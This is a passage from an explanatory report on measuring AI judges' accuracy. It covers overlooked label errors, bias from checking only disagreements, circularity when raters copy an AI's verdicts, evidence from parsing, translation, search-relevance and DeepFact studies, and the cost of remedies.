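Raters may still miss errors often. A model can reveal a false alarm by finding the supporting passage, but it can reveal a missed error only by noticing something the rater overlooked, and both can easily miss subtle errors. Even the two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues often overlooked them at first. Of the labels they changed after discussion, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent.

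Suppose that, in the invented example, the corrected labels mark 150 statements as false and the judge catches 130 of them. Its detection rate appears to be 87%. If the 30 shared errors are all false statements that both the rater and the judge accepted, there are actually 180 false statements and the detection rate is 72%. This is a drop of about 14 points, compared with only 3 points for accuracy.

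### Checking a sample of the agreements

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. Re-testing only the patients on whom the two tests disagree is called discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says this method is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration also called it inadequate on its own.

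The remedy is to re-check some of the agreements as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard*, by statisticians at the University of Minnesota and the medical company Becton Dickinson, shows that a sample can be enough and gives formulas for choosing its size. For an automatic judge, if a share *s* of the sampled agreements turns out to be wrong, then

estimated accuracy = (*A* × (1 − *s*) + *W*) ÷ *N*.

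In the invented example, a random sample of 200 of the 850 agreements would contain about seven shared errors. If it contained exactly seven, *s* would be 3.5%, and the estimate would be (850 × 0.965 + 90) ÷ 1,000, or 91.0%. The precision depends on the size of the sample:

| Agreements checked | Shared errors found, on average | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | ± 4.2 points |
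| 100 | 3.5 | ± 2.9 points |
| 200 | 7.1 | ± 1.9 points |
| 400 | 14.1 | ± 1.1 points |

A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 91% from 94%. Even if a sample of 100 agreements contains no errors, as many as 3% of all agreements could plausibly be wrong.

The people who check the sample need to be better at the task than the original raters. They should see agreements and disputes mixed together, without being shown either verdict.

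None of these studies reports such a check. The SAFE researchers sampled only disagreements, and Huang and colleagues audited only disagreements in the older datasets. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it. They list 222 items labeled by experts, about 40 more than were disputed, but don't say what the extra items were or report any result for them.

Seo and colleagues left 1,405 of their 1,749 items uninspected, including some disputes that the smaller model had filtered out. They acknowledge that these may contain more errors but say, without giving figures, that preliminary experiments suggested such cases were rare. Their annotators took about four minutes per item, so one person could have checked 200 of the uninspected items in about 13 hours.

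## Circularity when a judge is tested on labels that AI helped to make

When raters get help from an AI judge, they copy some of its mistakes into their labels. If researchers then test the same judge, or a similar one, against those labels, the test is circular because it counts the copied mistakes as correct answers.

### How copying raises a judge's score

Suppose an AI judge is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false items, and unassisted raters are right on 75. If their mistakes are independent, the items divide like this:

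| | Raters right | Raters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 60 | 20 |
| Judge wrong | 15 | 5 |

The judge and the raters agree on 65 items, the 60 that both get right and the 5 that both get wrong. Suppose the raters see the judge's verdicts and copy them on a random 40% of the items. Copying makes a difference only on the 35 items where they would have disagreed, so it changes 14 labels. Eight of these become right and six become wrong. The labels are now right on 77 items instead of 75, but the judge's score, measured by agreement with the labels, rises from 65 to 79 even though the judge hasn't changed.

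In general, let *J* be the judge's accuracy, *H* the accuracy of unassisted raters and *c* the share of items on which raters copy the judge. Then

agreement without copying: *A* = *J* × *H* + (1 − *J*) × (1 − *H*)

accuracy of the assisted labels = *c* × *J* + (1 − *c*) × *H*

the assistant's score on those labels = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *A*.

A different judge gets no automatic credit for the copied items. Its score is

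*c* × (its agreement with the assistant) + (1 − *c*) × (its agreement with unassisted raters).

Here is how four judges would score in the example:

| Judge | True accuracy | Score on unassisted labels | Score on assisted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| A similar model that agrees with the assistant on 90% of items | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| An unrelated model with independent mistakes | 80% | 65% | 66% |
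| A flawless judge | 100% | 75% | 77% |

In this model, the assistant scores higher than a judge that is never wrong whenever raters copy the assistant on more than (2*H* − 1) ÷ (2*H*) of the items. This threshold is a third when *H* is 75%, and it doesn't depend on the assistant's accuracy.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. If the judge and the unassisted raters are both wrong on a share *s* of the items, then

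*A* = *J* + *H* − 1 + 2*s*.

Independent mistakes give an *s* of 5% in the example. If *s* were 15%, the judge would agree with 85% of the labels before any copying and 91% afterwards. Copying would add only six points, but agreement with the unassisted labels would already overstate the judge's accuracy by five points. Removing AI assistance stops the copying but not the mistakes that people and models both make.

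### Measurements of the effect

Linguists had this problem long before chatbots, because they often make reference labels by correcting a program's output. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Trained students corrected three versions of the same 360 sentences, one labeled by another student and one by each parser. Nobody told them where the labels came from. The parsers then scored as follows:

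| Labels made by correcting | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Another student's work | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers are equally good by the first row, but each has a clear lead on labels made from its own output.

These results fit the formula well. Turbo's score would rise from 82.3% to 89.2% if the students had copied its output on 39% of the words. Since the parsers agreed with each other on 87.3% of the words, RBG should then score 84.1% on the same labels, and it scored 84.9%. For the labels made from RBG's output, the formula gives Turbo 83.9%, and it scored 84.4%. The labels also got worse. When another student compared the disputed grammatical labels without knowing their source, the student preferred the ones that began as human work 58–64% of the time.

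Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a larger effect with language models. In their experiment, 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations, mostly of quotes from discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. For each quote, they chose which of 20 themes applied, such as "Getting back to normal". A theme counted if at least three of five people chose it. Some crowdworkers worked alone, while others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1.

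The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of the crowd's labels that a model found with the share of the model's labels that the crowd also chose. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against unassisted labels. Each model scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. Taking a majority vote didn't prevent this increase, because all five people had seen the same suggestions. The crowd applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes without help and to 19 with GPT-4's help.

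This task was subjective, and people working alone often disagreed about which themes applied. There was no answer key, so it is unclear whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. People probably accept a suggestion more readily when judging whether a quote is about trust than when judging whether a date is correct, so the effect may differ in size in factual checking.

The DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues allows a calculation for factual checking. It reports how often raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences, separately for those the AI fact-checker got right and wrong. From these figures we can work out how often the raters agreed with the AI:

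| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 62% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 74% |

The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. Labels from raters who saw its verdicts would have overstated its accuracy by about 13 points, while the other two sets of labels would have been within about two points of the truth. These were the sentences on which the AI was least certain, so the numbers would differ for a whole dataset.

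Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied a related task in which assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. Assessors matched GPT-4o's verdicts 56% of the time when they worked without seeing them and 72% of the time when they could see them. We would expect this rise if assessors copied about 37% of the verdicts and judged the rest independently. However, the assisted and unassisted assessors worked on different topics, which could explain some of the difference.

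GPT-4o was often right when it disagreed with the assessors, so some of the additional agreement probably reflects better labels. Another person re-judged a sample of the disputes from scratch and, where the assessor had been unassisted, sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. If those verdicts are correct and assessors copied GPT-4o regardless of whether it was right, the 16 points of additional agreement raised the labels' accuracy by only about three points.

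### Translations with errors already marked

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) directly tested whether AI help makes raters careless. A program based on GPT-4 marked possible errors in German translations. Professional translators then corrected the marks and gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. They took 52 seconds per segment of text, versus 58 without the marks.

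The researchers garbled some translations (one sentence ended in "the meeting squirrels are never") and made sure the AI left the garbled words unmarked. Translators marked 56% of these planted errors without AI help and 71% with it, so seeing the AI's marks didn't stop them from looking for other errors. They also became more critical after the AI missed something obvious, accepting 73% of its marks in the next document compared with 84% in the one before. They showed no sign of editing less as the work went on.

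The test covers only errors that the AI missed, and nonsense is easier to notice than a subtle mistranslation. It doesn't measure how often translators accepted false marks. That matters because translations had an average of 1.63 marked errors with AI help and 0.45 without it, while the AI alone had marked 1.51. Riley and colleagues tested this with random false marks, and their translators left between an eighth and a quarter of them in place.

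Pairs of translators also agreed more when both had AI help. The correlation between the scores they assigned rose from 0.38 to 0.53, and the correlation between scores calculated from their marked errors rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the larger increase to the marks that both translators started with, but treat the smaller one as evidence of better work because the translators chose those scores themselves. The shared marks could have pushed those scores in the same direction too.

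Zouhar and colleagues recommend the method for comparing translation systems, but they warn against using it to test automatic judges. They also see a possible bias when it is used to compare systems. Both the AI and the assisted translators ranked GPT-4's translations first, which may be because a GPT-4 program had marked the errors or because GPT-4 was the best translator. They suggest marking errors with two different models to reduce the risk of bias.

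They also propose skipping translations in which the AI finds no errors, which would save up to 24% of the budget while barely changing the ranking of systems. This would be the worst form of circularity when testing a judge, because the AI's verdict would become the label without anyone checking it.

### The dispute over search engines

To compare search engines, researchers need labels that show how relevant each passage is to a query. NIST has organized such comparisons for decades at an event called TREC. Researchers in this field have argued about circularity since at least *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which describes a range of ways to divide the labeling between people and models.

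Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used 77 entries from the 2024 event. A GPT-4o program called UMBRELA graded passages from 0 to 3. NIST's assessors graded some topics without AI. For others, UMBRELA first removed passages it considered irrelevant, and for a third set the assessors also saw its grades for the remaining passages. The researchers then ranked the 77 entries by UMBRELA's grades and by the assessors'. This table shows how similar the rankings were, where 1 means the same order:

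| How assessors worked | Scores averaged over all topics | Single topics, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| AI removed passages | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| AI removed passages and showed its grades | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Seeing UMBRELA's grades seems to have moved assessors' own grades closer to them on single topics, but the overall rankings were already so similar that this made no visible difference. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace assessors for ranking systems, and that having people revise its grades brings no obvious benefit. They note that they had no second group of assessors to measure how much people disagree.

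Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that high overall agreement mostly reflects easy comparisons between good and bad systems. Among the top 20 systems, the correlation fell to 0.51. One team had GPT-4o choose the passages for its entry in order to exploit AI grading. That entry ranked fifth on UMBRELA's grades and 28th on the human assessors' grades.

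Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using UMBRELA to sort its results. The systems improved by human grades, but the correlation between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and −0.40 among the top five, where the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones. An AI judge can therefore improve a search engine that uses it but lose its value as a test of that engine. Only 27 topics had full human grades, so the figure for the top five is uncertain.

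Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, report that AI judges favor search engines that use language models. They compared such engines with artificial rankings that sorted passages by their human grades. Here are some of the scores, from queries used at TREC in 2019:

| How the passages were ranked | Score by human grades | Score by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
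| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scores its sister model above the supposedly perfect ranking. But keyword search, which uses no language model, gained as many points from the AI judge as the sister model did. The perfect ranking also has a circular advantage, because the same human grades determined both its order and its score. The experiment shows that the AI judge and the assessors disagree, but it is weak evidence that the AI judge favors other AI systems. The sister model's score is close to the maximum of 1, though, which may hide part of a real preference.

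Balog and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite passages and found no sign that the AI judge preferred the rewritten versions. They recommend using models to save assessors' time, not to replace them.

### What each remedy costs

Raters can record a verdict before they see the AI's. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled texts by characteristics of the speaker and saw model outputs only afterward. When an expert reviewed the labels that differed from the models' outputs, the annotators' original labels were usually correct, but the annotators had often missed about half of the labels that applied. Without AI help, many of these omissions might have stayed in the data.

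This order costs a second look at some or all of the items, but it leaves a developer with two sets of labels. The revised ones are probably more accurate, while the original ones are fairer for testing the AI that prompted the revisions. In the invented example, all three judges with a true accuracy of 80% score 65% on the original labels. That is too low as an estimate of accuracy, but a developer who knows the raters' accuracy can correct it:

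*J* = (*A* − (1 − *H*)) ÷ (2*H* − 1) = (0.65 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 80%.

The correction assumes that the judge and the raters make mistakes independently, and it can be badly wrong when they don't. If both were wrong on the same 10 items instead of 5, they would agree on 75% of items, and the formula would estimate the judge's accuracy at 100%.

A cheaper option is to have people label only a random sample without AI help. With 200 claims, the margin of error is about seven points, which is small enough to detect a 14-point inflation but too large to rank two judges with similar scores. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues spent, the sample would cost $1,500. The same kinds of raters should label the sets with and without AI help, or differences in skill could be mistaken for an effect of that help.

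In the DeepMind data, showing raters quotations without verdicts hardly inflated the AI's score. Raters were at least as accurate with the quotations as without them, though they took longer. Some circularity remains because the AI chooses what raters read and can lead them to share its mistakes.

Using an assistant from a different model family than the judge is easy, but it may not help much. Thakur and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 the cases where GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, and it sided with GPT-4o far more often. When Schroeder and colleagues tested Llama on the theme labels, it scored 0.62 with GPT-4's labels as the answer key and 0.44 with the crowd's. Models from different companies can evidently be similar enough to inflate each other's scores. Some of that agreement may come from both models being right, so a developer should measure how often they make the same mistake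 on items with known answers.

Planted errors provide such items. Developers can use them to check whether raters copy the assistant, but only if the set includes both errors that the assistant missed and true statements that it wrongly rejected. They can also score a judge on these items without using raters' labels. Writing the items and confirming the right answers takes work, and a judge's score on planted errors may not match its performance on real ones.

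Finally, people can write the criteria and leave only the matching to an AI. In Dietz's prototype, an expert highlights important passages in several answers or takes notes on them, and the AI may then reword the notes but not add new points. The expert sees the answers in random order, without the names of the systems that wrote them. Because the expert chooses the points, the AI doesn't decide what matters, but experts can forget points or get them wrong, as the doctors who wrote HealthBench's criteria sometimes did. The tool also shows experts which answers the AI would match to a criterion so that they can reword the criterion, which could lead them to adapt their criteria to one model's habits. Dietz reports no user trial that would show how often this happens or how much time the method takes.

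### How circular DeepFact's scores are

*DeepFact* uses two of these remedies, verdicts before assistance and planted errors. But Huang and colleagues score each AI verifier only after its accepted objections have changed the labels. Their results for the 143 hidden claims show how this affected the first verifier, which was right on 72.7% of them:

| Verifier | Score on labels before the audit | Score on labels after the audit |
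|---|---|---|
| The first AI verifier | 56% | 81% |
| An equally accurate verifier with independent mistakes | 55% | 64% |
| A flawless verifier | 61% | 80% |

The last two rows are calculated for hypothetical verifiers. Before the audit, the labels had so many mistakes that they understated the AI's accuracy by 17 points, and afterwards they overstated it by eight. The audited labels therefore gave a better estimate of the AI's accuracy but were much less fair for comparing it with other verifiers. On those labels, the AI would have scored one claim higher than a flawless verifier. The experts audited carefully, so careful auditing alone doesn't make the comparison fair.

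The published ranking scores all systems against the final labels, but only three of them had been able to raise objections. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, took part with GPT-4.1 and later with GPT-5, scoring 83.4% and 87.2% respectively. GPT-Researcher scored 69.1%, the highest among systems that hadn't taken part and weren't versions of DeepFact-Eval.

Some evidence suggests that circularity doesn't explain most of this lead. DeepFact-Eval scored 81.5% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had raised no objections. SmolAgents scored only 68.8%, even though it was the verifier in the first audit. Huang and colleagues also say that no rival system beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, whose answers don't depend on an audit. But the Gemini version searches and reads in the same way as the versions that helped change the labels, so it could share some of their advantage.

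Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can adapt the labels to the reasoning or search habits of the AI systems involved. Their planned expert re-audits would work better if the experts judged some claims without seeing the current label or the AI's reasons. The researchers also plan to audit a new verifier's objections only if it does better on the hidden claims than the current labels do. A weaker verifier could not then correct mistakes that the stronger ones share.

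They could report each verifier's score on the hidden claims and on the experts' original labels next to its score on the final labels. They could also audit the final labels that differ from GPT-Researcher's verdicts, which are about 192 of the 621. The third audit covered a similar number of claims (182) and took less than 9% of the time that the experts had spent on their original labels.
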